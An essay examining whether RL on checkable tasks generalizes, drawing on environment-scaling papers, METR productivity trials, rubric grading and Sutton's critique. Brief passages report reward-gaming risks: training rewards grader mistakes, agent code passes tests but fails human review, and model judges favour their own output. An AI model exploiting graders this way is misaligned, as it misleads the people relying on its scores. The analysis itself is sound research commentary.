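The best way to test Amodei's claim is to vary the number of environments while holding the amount of training constant. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) did this with environments that each generate unlimited problems of one type, such as sorting a list, solving a Sudoku or finding an integral. It trained four models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on 1, 4, 16 or 256 environments, with an otherwise identical setup, and tested them on 2,500 problems from 50 environments not used in training. All four models did better when trained on more environments. The amount of data can't explain this, because even a single environment never runs out of problems.

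The group then took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving after more than 20,000 GPU-hours of RL on about 136,000 problems. Another 3,600 GPU-hours of the same training raised its average score on six tests of mathematics, coding and logic by 0.49 points. About 1,100 GPU-hours on 400 new environments raised it by 3.37 points. The new environments also adjusted their difficulty as the model improved, so variety doesn't explain the whole gain. Still, what the model learned from these artificial puzzles carried over to standard benchmarks.

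In October 2026, He, Chen and colleagues measured the effect of different kinds of variety in training in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. They trained models of 4 to 14 billion parameters to use tools, fix software, and operate websites and apps. They defined loss as the negative logarithm of the success rate, which behaves like the loss in pre-training, and found that it falls as a power law in each kind of variety. The last column of the table uses their exponents to show how much doubling each kind of variety reduces the part of the loss that it can still remove.

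| What the developer adds | Exponent | Cut per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| New worlds (another code repository, app or site) | 0.44 | 26% |
| New tools, rules or checkers in the same world | 0.28 | 18% |
| New tasks | 0.24–0.27 | 15–17% |
| More attempts at the same tasks | 0.11 | 7% |
| Fresh content only, such as another bug in the same repository | 0.07 | 5% |

The clearest result comes from software repair. A model trained on 64 environments built as variations on a single repository succeeded on 18.0% of tasks in repositories it had never seen. With the same amount of training on 64 environments spread over eight repositories, it succeeded on 26.1%. He and colleagues also found that adding tasks hardly helps when there are few environments. The number of environments mattered more than the number of tasks, which mattered more than the number of repeated attempts, in all 21 combinations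 of model, training method and field that they tried.

This is the strongest public evidence that breadth in RL leads to generalization, and it provides a scaling law for that effect. It also clears up some confusion about the term "environment scaling." *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) criticizes the use of that term for three different things: collecting more attempts on a fixed benchmark, adding tasks under the same rules, and building worlds with different rules. In measurements by He and colleagues, doubling the number of worlds helped almost four times as much as doubling the number of attempts.

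Other results from 2026 also show gains, but smaller ones. In *ToolVerse* (2026), going from 100 to 422 training environments raised the score on a test of tool use from 35.0% to 37.5%, a little over one point per doubling. *EnvFactory* (2026) reports steady gains in three small models as environments increased from 50 to 75 to 85. It describes the returns as diminishing because the last step gained less, but that step added only 10 environments, compared with 25 in the step before. *CUA-Gym* (2026) finds a modest benefit from more environments in computer use, but it tested this by training the model to imitate a stronger one, because repeating full RL runs would have cost too much. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026), a Llama model with 8 billion parameters trained on 20,000 artificial coding problems from four environments did better on mathematics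 tests than the same model trained on 25,000 real coding contest problems.

### Can labs build enough worlds?

An exponent of 0.44 is steep for a scaling law, but returns still diminish sharply. Halving the removable loss takes about five times as many worlds. Cutting it by 90% takes almost 190 times as many, so a lab with 1,000 distinct worlds would need nearly 190,000.

Zeng and colleagues built their 400 environments by hand, after finding that those made by leading language models needed human correction to be clear, varied and hard to exploit. Since then, *AgentMercury* (2026) has described 4,326 machine-made business environments with 43,300 tasks. One training run used 3,200 of those tasks, covering 2,313 environments and 1,438 industries. A machine-made environment costs about $4, according to He and colleagues. At that price, making one environment for every web page in GPT-2's training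 data would cost about $33 million, which a large lab could afford.

It is less clear that such environments would really differ from one another. The generator that He and colleagues used for mathematics and code ran out after 384 distinct structures. They think a new world, such as a repository with a working setup and a reliable checker, probably costs more than $40. *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (2026) warns that researchers usually measure variety by surface features, such as the wording of tasks or the industry they come from, which may not reflect the variety of abilities a model learns. Expense forms for a dentist and a florist may count as coming from two industries but teach the same skill. Web text had less of this problem because millions of people wrote it for their own purposes.

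All these experiments are tiny compared with the training of a leading model. The largest run by He and colleagues used about 8 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly 8,000 times less than Epoch AI's estimate for the RL training of DeepSeek-R1. Its success rate was within half a point of their prediction from smaller runs, but that prediction covered only a fourfold increase in compute. The software-repair environments came from just 11 repositories, so nobody knows whether the exponent would hold for thousands. He and colleagues are confident in the ranking of the exponents but not in their exact values, and they leave leading models to future work.

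A larger model could benefit either more or less than a small one from training on many tasks. It has learned more strategies in pre-training for RL to draw on, and the chess experiments by Shen and colleagues suggest that better pre-training makes RL more productive, which would support Amodei's case. But a leading model may already have trained on thousands of environments, and so may already have made the easy gains from variety. The experiments on small models show that training on a wider range of tasks can help, and that a model can lose skills its training leaves out, but not how much closer to general ability more environments would bring a leading model. All the training tasks in these experiments also had answers that a program could check, and *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) finds that gains carry over unevenly between such tasks and open-ended ones.

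## From tasks that can be checked to tasks that cannot

Amodei was more confident about coding than about work that is hard to check, such as planning a Mars mission, making a discovery like CRISPR or writing a novel. Patel took this distinction as a sign of weak generalization. He pointed out that people are good at both tasks with a clear score and tasks without one. Someone who sorts tasks by whether a program can grade them perhaps expects little of what a model learns on one kind to help with the other.

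Amodei replied, "No, this is why I'm almost sure." He said he already saw skills carrying over, but he gave no example, test or figure. When Patel pressed him, he said "It's not a binary thing" and accepted that the skills might not carry over to some tasks.

Amodei and Patel disagree about how much training transfers from tasks that can be checked to tasks that cannot, and the amount matters a lot. Patel doubted that weak transfer would be enough even to automate software engineering, because the job includes judgments that no test can check. His example was Amodei's long memos about his vision. Amodei answered that writing those is the company's job, not a software engineer's, but he agreed that engineers write design documents.

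### What makes a task checkable

Being checkable is different from having a right answer. Helen Toner illustrates the difference with two examples in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*. Whether a certain reaction will produce a certain chemical has a definite answer, but somebody has to run the experiment to find out. A poem that must obey a set of formal constraints has no single right answer, but a program can check the constraints at once. RL suits the poem better than the chemistry because a model can practise only as often as something can score its attempts.

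Even small experiments produce a large number of rollouts. One of Cheng and colleagues' mathematics runs produced 1.6 million, and an expert who spent five minutes marking each one would need about 67 years of full-time work.

Amodei's three examples are hard to check for different reasons. A Mars mission clearly succeeds or fails, but finding out takes years and costs billions. Researchers can confirm a discovery like CRISPR in a laboratory once someone has had the idea, but they have no early test for which odd observations are worth following. Readers disagree about a novel even when it is finished. Simulations might get around the first problem and many cheap experiments the second, but neither would help much with the novel.

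Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, wrote in 2025 that progress would depend on how many more fields developers can grade automatically and how much training in those fields improves everything else. Amodei's reply to Patel addressed only the second factor. Toner expected developers to find automatic grading for a small share of what people want from AI. She expected training on that share to improve other skills enough that many other fields would each need only a few hundred or a few thousand hand-picked examples. That is close to Amodei's view, but she presented it as a guess and added that researchers can't predict how performance on one task will generalize to another.

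### From lines of code to jobs

Because coding is the best case for Amodei, it matters what he thinks the models will do there. His forecast about 90% of code was only the first of several milestones, which he told Patel are far apart:

1. Models write 90% of the lines of code.
2. Models write all of them.
3. Models do 90% of a software engineer's tasks from start to finish, including compiling, setting up computing clusters, testing features and writing memos.
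4. Models do all of the tasks that engineers do today.
5. Demand for software engineers falls by 90%.

He said engineers could still have jobs after the fourth milestone, because they could manage the models or take on higher-level work. He also expected the fifth to come, and thought the industry was moving through the list "super fast".

Patel objected that the early milestones are weak evidence of productivity. He argued that compilers, which translate programmers' code into machine instructions, already "write" all the software that computers run, and nobody counts that as 100% automation. He also noted that people reported starting many projects with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but he saw no large increase in products and features that wouldn't otherwise exist.

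Amodei agreed about the difference between lines and productivity. His estimate of a 15–20% speed-up is modest for a company where, he said, some engineers no longer wrote any code. He mentioned Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that explains how both can be true. If AI makes a share *f* of the work *s* times as fast and leaves the rest alone, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

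1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose coding takes up half of a research team's time. Making coding 1.5 times as fast would speed up the whole team by 20%, which is about Amodei's figure. Making it eight times as fast would speed up the team by 78%. Even instant coding would only double the team's pace, because the other half of the work would take as long as before.

### Are programmers really faster?

Patel had a more awkward piece of evidence, a randomized trial from 2025 by METR, a non-profit organization that tests frontier AI models. Simon Willison, a programmer, described the design on his blog. Sixteen experienced developers listed tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. With AI they took 19% longer. The same developers misjudged the effect by about 40 percentage points, believing that the tools had saved them time. (Patel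 remembered the result as a 20% drop in the code they got merged, but the trial measured time.)

Amodei answered that inside Anthropic the gain was "really unambiguous". He said the company was under too much commercial pressure to fool itself and saw the results every few months when it launched a model. Patel pointed out that feeling productive is what one would expect from the trial's results. He also asked why Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind kept overtaking one another if the best coding model gave its owner a large advantage. Amodei said the speed-up had until recently been too small to separate the companies but was now snowballing. He added that other developers used Anthropic's models for their own coding, which would spread the benefit.

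Eleven days after the interview, METR (2026) published a follow-up with newer tools, and it has released other measurements since. The table lists these results alongside those of the original trial, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| When | Who took part | What METR measured | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| February–June 2025 | 16 experienced developers | Time per task | 19% longer (2% to 39% longer) |
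| From August 2025 | 10 of the same developers | Time per task | 18% shorter (38% shorter to 9% longer) |
| From August 2025 | 47 new developers | Time per task | 4% shorter (15% shorter to 9% longer) |
| February–April 2026 | 349 technical workers | Their own estimates | 3 times the speed, 1.4 to 2 times the value |

Neither group in the follow-up showed a clear effect, since both ranges include zero. But METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so the keenest users stayed out of the trial. Between 30% and 50% of participants also admitted holding back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without AI. One avoided any task that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some developers from taking part.

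The survey has the opposite bias. People who like AI tools are more likely to answer a questionnaire about them, and only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. But the survey usefully distinguishes speed from value. A researcher may use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the project may hardly need a dashboard. METR (2026) looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them, and concluded that both were exaggerating. METR's own staff, who know about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

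METR's later experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoids some of these problems by giving everyone the same task. Participants had eight hours of active work to make a training script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, assigned at random. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a pilot on a task with a very clear score, and it compared two models, so it doesn't show how much either helps compared with working alone. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that better models only make people feel faster.

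### What happened inside Anthropic

None of these studies measures the pace of research at Anthropic, which Amodei gave a figure for. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes an assessment by METR that came closer in the autumn. A small team spent 11 weeks looking at internal performance data, training compute and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. On a simple reading, AI was then adding about 80% to the pace, four or five times Amodei's February figure.

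The estimate of a doubling is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other labs. Outsiders can't check it very well. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help competitors.

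*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR saw the private version of the same report and calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. METR had been much more critical of the company's evidence in a review published in May, which faulted Anthropic's staff survey for its sample size and the framing of its questions (METR, 2026).

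Lines of code grew much faster than research did. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. Thomas Kwa of METR argued in July that, under standard economic assumptions, an increase that large means coding agents alone must have made individual researchers more than twice as productive. His argument assumes that a new line of code is worth as much as an old one, but AI-written code can be wordier. Even if he is right, a company's progress also depends on how much compute its researchers have for experiments, so doubling their output would not necessarily double the company's rate of progress.

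So Patel was right that lines of code are a poor measure, but the speed-up does seem to have been real and growing, as Amodei said. METR's estimate covers well-defined tasks, though, and is little evidence of progress on the others.

### A task must also be repeatable

Patel sharpened his objection in June 2026, in an essay called *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. He argued that a lab needs both a reliable check and the ability to run the same task many times in parallel from the same starting state. He calls the second requirement "grindability". Coding meets it because a developer can copy a software project into a thousand identical containers and let a thousand agents try to add the same feature.

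GRPO scores each attempt against the average of its group, so it needs repeated attempts at the same task. With a single attempt, the average is that attempt's own score, and the model learns nothing. Other methods can learn from single attempts, but they need many similar tasks to estimate what a normal result would have been.

Patel's main example is computer use, in which a model operates ordinary programs and websites. Success is easy to check, for example by whether an order was placed. Yet he thought progress had been much slower than in mathematics and coding. A thousand agents can't practise the same purchase on Amazon's real website, because Amazon would detect and block them. Labs can build copies of common applications, but in June he considered this too laborious to do at scale. He expected rapid progress once models could write accurate copies themselves.

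In February, Amodei recalled to Patel that models scored about 15% on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, when Anthropic released its first computer-use model about 15 months earlier. The score had since risen to 65–70%, he said. He thought the models still had to become more reliable, and that this was one of the things holding back their use at work.

The latest figures come from a newer version of the test, OSWorld 2.0, so they aren't directly comparable with the earlier scores. OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, at roughly 40 minutes per task, and 65.7% for its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, at roughly 75 minutes. Astra's score is only 7 points higher, but it successfully completes about twice as many tasks in the same time. It still fails more than one task in four, which is a high failure rate for work such as preparing a tax return.

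A rise of 50 points in 15 months looks slow only when compared with progress in mathematics. Patel also names other possible causes of a lag. Models see far less good visual data than text in pre-training, and an hour of video takes up about a million tokens. Computer use therefore differs from coding in more than repetition, which makes it a weak test of his idea.

His argument is more convincing for work that no lab can reproduce. He asks how anyone would train a model to build a business, win court cases or help a candidate win an election. Results can take months or years, and if a company succeeds, nobody can rerun its history with one decision changed at a time to find out which ones mattered. If every attempt took a year, even a short run of 200 training steps would take 200 years.

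Amodei can answer that a model doesn't have to practise founding companies if it can learn planning, persuasion and bookkeeping elsewhere. The argument then depends again on how far skills carry over. Patel's refinement still matters, because it reduces the range of tasks where RL can work directly. Under Amodei's original division, a profitable business would count as checkable because anyone can read the accounts, whereas Patel's refinement puts it in the same group as the Mars mission.

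### Grading with rubrics and models

Labs can also try to turn judgment into a score, rather than rely on transfer alone. Besides human preferences, Amodei mentioned "higher-order versions of that" as a source of rewards for RL.

One way is to have a language model grade the attempts against a rubric, or list of criteria. For a legal memo on whether a tenant can leave early, an expert might give four points for finding the right clause in the lease, three for applying the correct notice period, two for answering the landlord's best argument and one for putting the conclusion first. The grading model then checks which criteria each memo meets. A memo that only finds the right clause and puts the conclusion first gets 5 out of 10. After grading, the training works as it does for mathematics. Partial credit even helps, because eight memos are less likely to have identical scores than eight right-or-wrong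 answers, so fewer groups are wasted.

This can work because judging is often easier than doing. Toner says she is a terrible designer but can tell a professional logo from an amateur one. She worries that nothing guarantees the grading model will reward what people care about. A memo can satisfy all four criteria and still advise the tenant badly if the expert didn't think to list something important. The problem is worse in RL than in ordinary marking because training favours whatever earns points, including mistakes the grader misses.

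Even the tests used in coding leave such gaps. METR (2025) had an AI agent attempt a small set of tasks from its developer trial. The agent's code often passed all the tests but very rarely passed a review by hand. Training a model only to pass such tests does little to teach it what else a reviewer wants.

Baig, Joren and Benton measured how well models judge research in *TASTE* (August 2026). They asked models to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for random guessing. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November with three newer models, two scored near chance and one scored below it.

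With only 92 pairs, the 60% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so the best model may have been little better than chance. If its true accuracy was 60% and its errors are random, a lab could still get a useful training signal by collecting about ten times as many judgments as it would need from a judge with 77% accuracy. That is affordable when a judgment costs a few cents. Errors that all point the same way are worse, because averaging doesn't remove them. Epoch AI found an error of this kind in November, when models preferred their own output to better work by people. A lab that used such a model as its grader would train its next model to imitate the grader's writing.

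*TASTE* tested models as judges but didn't train anything on their verdicts, so it can't show that such training would fail. Research proposals may also be especially hard to judge. Noticing that a memo cites the wrong clause, for example, takes much less taste.

### What the models of late 2026 can do

Since the interview, AI has improved more on checkable tasks than even most optimists expected. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Benjamin Todd, who describes himself as more bullish than most, had predicted a top score of 32% by the end of 2026. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, his October review of AI forecasts, he reports that models had reached 94% by September.

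In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct the next day. It is an extreme example of checkable work, because no human judgment is needed to decide whether the proof is valid. But Lean can't be used to determine which of several unfinished ideas will succeed. Alpöge says that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". So the proof shows what models can do when a perfect check exists, with some human help in choosing the approach, which had no such check.

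Results are more mixed on less well-defined work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. That code is easier to test than most research, so ease of checking isn't the only thing that makes a task easy for a model.

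Outside evaluators have tried to test ordinary work directly. For the Remote Labor Index, people compare an AI's finished freelance project with a human professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5's work was at least as good on 15.8% of projects. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index first came out. AI has improved rapidly on this work, which people judge, but its work was still worse than the professional's on about five projects in six.

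Epoch AI tested models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that benchmarks usually overstate how well AI does real jobs, partly because their makers choose tasks that are easy to grade. In the first round, in October, the leading models met about 65% of the criteria. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the second round. GPT-6.2 Astra also averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more, but no model met the standard Epoch expects of an employee on any task.

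A score of 82% is compatible with a record of no successes. If a task had ten independent requirements and a model met each of them 82% of the time, it would meet all ten only 14% of the time. But Epoch describes failures of judgment rather than random slips. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempt and had trouble picking out the key findings. This is what one would expect if skills had only partly carried over. Two Claude models did, however, match a contractor at analysing a data centre.

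The two leading models also roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores, despite the 17-point gap on real work. A lab that tracked only easily graded benchmarks would have missed that gap. Anthropic's model may generalize better, or Anthropic may have trained it on more work of this kind.

METR found a similar split in Claude Mythos 5.2, a more capable Anthropic model. Before its release, METR (2026) judged it "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks" but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. Ethan Mollick (2026) is more generous in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. He defines AGI as AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, and says Fable 5.2 is "almost" there. In his experience, the remaining gaps are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors or invented facts.

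The record doesn't fully support either man. The strongest results are on checkable work, as both expected. Scores on less checkable work are also rising, in some cases very fast, which fits Amodei's claim better than the view that RL only drills models for tests. But the gap between the two kinds of work hasn't closed, and its pattern is roughly the one Amodei described when he explained how he might be wrong.

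### How much of this is due to RL?

Amodei claimed that RL on checkable tasks also improves performance on tasks that can't be checked. A rising score on open-ended work doesn't establish this, because several other things changed at the same time. Pre-training improved quickly, and models now spend more compute on each answer. The Center for AI Safety also gave the newer models in its test better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and keep track of its work, so the models alone don't account for even the rise from 2.5% to 15.8%.

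The METR team that worked at Anthropic was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. If so, much of the extra progress came from better methods and data, and that progress isn't evidence that the return on RL compute has held up.

In a clean test, researchers would train one pre-trained model with RL on checkable tasks only. People would grade its open-ended work before and after, with the model given the same number of tokens and the same scaffolding each time. The small-model experiments on transfer come close, but they rely on automatic scoring. The leading labs could run the full test, and Amodei's remark suggests that Anthropic has seen something like it, but none of them has published one.

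Without such a test, it is hard even to tell transfer from direct training. Toner ran into this in 2025 with OpenAI's Deep Research, a product that searches the web and writes reports. OpenAI said it had used RL on new browsing tasks made for research. Toner couldn't tell whether a model trained mostly on mathematics and code had needed only a little extra practice to become a good researcher, as Amodei would expect, or whether OpenAI had found a way to grade research automatically and trained on that at scale. The same question applies to every model in the 2026 results. The more that labs train with rubrics and model graders, the fewer open-ended tasks will be left for measuring transfer.

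## Why build training environments if models can learn on the fly?

When Amodei mentioned "The Bitter Lesson" in support of his hypothesis, Patel raised an objection that he drew from Richard Sutton, who wrote the essay, though he wasn't sure Sutton would put it this way. The objection was roughly that a system with the core of human learning would not need billions of dollars' worth of data and compute, plus purpose-built environments, to learn Excel, PowerPoint or a web browser. On this view, labs have to build in these skills because the models lack that core, which means "we're scaling the wrong thing".

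An office worker can learn to get by in an unfamiliar spreadsheet program by clicking around for an afternoon, without a practice copy or hundreds of graded tasks.

### What Sutton himself argues

Sutton's own complaint is much more about where the data comes from than about how much of it models need. In Patel's September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, Sutton described intelligence as the ability to achieve goals and said that it grows out of experience, as an agent acts, sees what happens and adjusts. A language model learns what a person would say, which Sutton considers different from learning what will happen. Patel suggested that predicting the next token was also a goal, but Sutton disagreed because predicting a token "doesn't change the world".

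RL seems to supply the missing goals, and Patel pointed out that models trained with it had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton thought mathematics was a special case. He said that working out the consequences of known rules is a kind of planning, whereas in the physical world an agent has to learn the consequences of its actions.

Sutton also said that "we're not seeing transfer anywhere". He thinks the usual training procedure finds a solution to the training problems, but nothing in it favours solutions that carry over to others. When models do generalize, he credits the researchers who kept adjusting them until they did. His view is hard to reconcile with experiments by He and colleagues, in which models trained on more software repositories fixed more bugs in repositories not used in training, though Sutton could reply that people chose the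 repositories.

He wants agents to keep learning mainly because of what he calls the big world hypothesis. The world is so much more complex than any agent that nobody can teach an agent everything in advance. For example, someone starting a job has to learn what their particular clients and colleagues like, and no training set contains that.

Sutton has since founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 podcast interview, Sutton called the labs' use of synthetic data "a big mistake", because a small program can generate only a small world. Javed asked who would produce such data if all the labs' engineers went on vacation. He gave the example of a drone that flies by echolocation. Experts would first have to work out what data the drone needed, whereas he wants it to learn from its own flights. The interviewers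 objected that some self-driving car companies had trained mainly in simulation, with good results. Javed replied that engineers had to repair those simulations whenever they failed to match the road, and that agents should build and correct their own simulations.

So Sutton and Javed would object to a copy of Excel because people have to build it and decide what goes into it. They would accept a great deal of training beforehand. "We can do as much pre-training as we want", Javed said, provided that learning continues while people use the model. Sutton even called language models an amazing scientific breakthrough, worth perhaps a quarter of intelligence. (Both men now have a company whose prospects depend on the other three-quarters.)

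Patel doesn't share all of Sutton's view either. In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (October 2025), he summed up one of Sutton's points by calling RL environments "human furnished playgrounds", but he argued that imitating people gives RL a starting point. Nobody could have trained a model to win Olympiad medals from random weights. He compared this with AlphaGo, which learned from human games first and still became superhuman, even though AlphaZero later did better without them. He therefore thinks language models could lead to AGI, though he doubts they will do so soon.

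### Patel's dilemma

He had set out the reason for that doubt in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. The labs were building skills such as web browsing and financial modelling into their models, and he saw two possibilities:

- Models will soon learn on the job by themselves, which makes all this training pointless.
- They will not, which means that AGI is not near.

Patel found it confusing that the same people expected AGI within a few years and were enthusiastic about the current kind of RL. People don't need to rehearse every program they might use.

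He thought robotics showed the tension best. A person with very little practice can steer an existing robot by remote control well enough to do useful work, so the hardware is good enough. But developers still have to visit a thousand homes to collect examples of folding laundry.

His other example came from a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. Part of the biologist's work was to look at slides and decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. The researcher said that image classification was a textbook problem and that "we could easily train for that". Patel thought this missed the point, because another lab prepares its slides differently and next week the biologist will have some other small task. He thought a separate training pipeline for each task wasn't worth building, and that human workers are valuable because they don't need one.

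Some people had told Patel that the labs need this clumsy training only to create an automated AI researcher, which will then work out how to learn as people do. He found it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn could solve a problem people have worked on for most of a century. He also noted that an AI researcher doesn't need a consultant's PowerPoint skills. He argued that labs that pay to teach those skills must expect their models to keep generalizing poorly.

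### How Amodei answered

Amodei said he could speak only for Anthropic, where "the goal is not to teach the model every possible skill". Anthropic wants variety in the training environments, as in GPT-2's web text, so that the model will generalize beyond what it trained on. A copy of Excel would be one sample among thousands and would be useful even if no customer used Excel.

He also denied that RL caused the puzzle, because pre-training too needs far more data than a person does. This is true, but it broadens Patel's objection, since the missing ability is then absent from pre-training as well as RL.

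Amodei used evolution to explain the difference. A human brain starts life with regions already connected to particular inputs and outputs, while a model starts as random numbers, so training has to do some of what evolution did for us. He placed both pre-training and RL somewhere between evolution and the learning of a single lifetime, and learning within a session between long-term and short-term human learning. Patel asked why companies build environments to teach models to use Slack if models already learn efficiently within a session.

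Amodei's best answer to that is breadth, and it resolves the first half of the dilemma. Training isn't pointless if it produces the ability to learn on the job. People can pick up a new job in months, but that doesn't make their years at school a waste.

Amodei answers the second half of the dilemma by denying that AGI has to learn as people do. "Once you learn all those skills, you have them", he told Patel, and he said a pre-trained model already knows more than he does about samurai, baseball and electronics. He thought that broad training and learning within a session "may just be enough" for a country of geniuses, though he didn't know for sure. His position is consistent, so the dilemma doesn't disprove it. Whether it is true depends on how well broad training generalizes to tasks it didn't include. The biologist's slides are a hard case because nobody will have thought to include them.

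### What the labs buy

The labs' purchases should be varied if Amodei is right about breadth, and should look like a list of products the labs want to sell if Dwarkesh Patel is right. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Dylan Patel, 2026), a January 2026 report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, counts more than 35 companies selling environments. Most have fewer than 20 employees and only one to three customers.

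Developers copy websites such as DoorDash and Uber Eats to train agents to work reliably on the real ones. A copy often costs about $20,000, and OpenAI had bought hundreds. Other companies sell imitations of Slack, Salesforce or Gmail, which labs can combine with other tasks. For example, a model halfway through a programming task may receive a message on the imitation Slack with a request for a different feature.

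Coding environments are most in demand, and Kourabi and Patel believe that buyers have acquired failed start-ups just for their private code. Little public code can be turned into usable tasks. One automated pipeline began with 450,000 proposed changes to software projects and ended with 21,336 tasks, fewer than one in twenty.

The larger expense is the doctors, lawyers and financiers who write tasks, example solutions and marking schemes. Surge, one of the firms that recruit them, was taking in nearly $1 billion a year. Anthropic was working with more than a dozen environment companies and was often a new company's first customer. OpenAI used fewer suppliers but spent more on data overall, and was building its own team of experts to spend less on suppliers' margins.

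Kourabi and Patel's reporting supports both men to some extent. They attribute better slides and spreadsheets directly to extra RL training, which is the skill-by-skill teaching that Dwarkesh Patel describes. In Amodei's favor, they also report that labs want more variety as well as more tasks, and that spending had picked up in photography, music and design.

But the prices weaken his inference about what the labs expect. Three hundred copied websites at $20,000 each cost $6 million, which is very little for a company that spends billions on compute, and the lab can use them again for its next model. Even a lab that was sure its models would learn unaided in two years would buy them to sell a better product this year. Expert data costs far more, but the same reasoning applies while customers are paying for the results. The purchases show that the labs don't have a human-like learner now,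 which Amodei never claimed, but they are weak evidence of when the labs expect to have one.

### Teaching a skill once

Unlike an employee, a model can also be copied along with what it has learned. Suppose a lab spends $1 million to teach a model a skill that a person could learn in 20 hours. If the person's time costs $50 an hour, teaching the person costs $1,000. The model costs a thousand times as much to teach, but the lab breaks even once the model's copies do work that would otherwise have required teaching 1,000 people.

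Sutton likes this argument too. He told Patel that learning something once and copying it would be "a huge savings", and he thought this mattered much more than learning from people. Patel accepted the argument for common tools in December 2025. By June 2026 he had gone further, writing in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that labs can be "ludicrously inefficient" at training and still make money, because they spread the cost over billions of sessions.

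But if only three people in one laboratory need a skill, teaching them costs $3,000, while teaching the model still costs $1 million. Patel thinks most jobs are full of such skills, which is consistent with Sutton's big world hypothesis. Patel would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than it was in June 2026, since they too deal every day with problems unlike anything in the training data.

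### How large is the data gap?

In his June essay, Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. Over 18 years of 16-hour days, that comes to about 210 million words, which he rounds to 200 million tokens. He estimates that leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens and calls the difference "close to a million fold".

That is the top of the range. Ten trillion tokens would be 50,000 times the human figure, and 100 trillion would be 500,000 times. Among open models with known token counts, Meta's Llama 3.1 trained on about 15 trillion tokens, or 75,000 times the human figure, and Llama 4 Scout trained on about 40 trillion, or 200,000 times. Even so, the gap is much wider than the 1,000 to 10,000 times that Amodei estimated in 2023.

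Patel doesn't think evolution can account for it. He writes that the human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, of which only 1–2% codes for proteins, while the weights of a leading model take up terabytes. (At two bits per DNA letter, the genome holds closer to 0.75 gigabytes, which strengthens his argument.) Evolution can't have passed on anything like a set of trained weights, because they wouldn't fit in the genome. He suggests that evolution found good settings and loss functions for the brain, which then does the equivalent of training within a lifetime.

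This rules out the idea that babies are born pre-trained. Amodei's version was looser, and the genome could hold a wiring plan for the brain's main regions. But if evolution supplied something that compact, it was probably a better way of learning, which is very close to what Patel said the models lack. That would also fit poorly with Amodei's hypothesis, which holds that clever methods matter little.

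### What a larger model would save

Larger models learn more from each token, so size might explain part of the difference. Patel compares roughly 100 trillion synapses in the brain with about 5 trillion parameters in a leading model. If a synapse counts as one parameter, the brain is 20 times larger. He argues that even an infinitely large model would need only about ten times less data.

The argument uses a formula from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the paper that introduced the Chinchilla model:

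L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- *L* is the pre-training loss, and *E* is the part that no model can remove.
- *N* is the number of parameters, and *A/N^a* is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size.
- *D* is the number of training tokens, and *B/D^b* is the extra loss that comes from limited data.
- The fitted exponents are about 0.34 for *a* and 0.28 for *b*.

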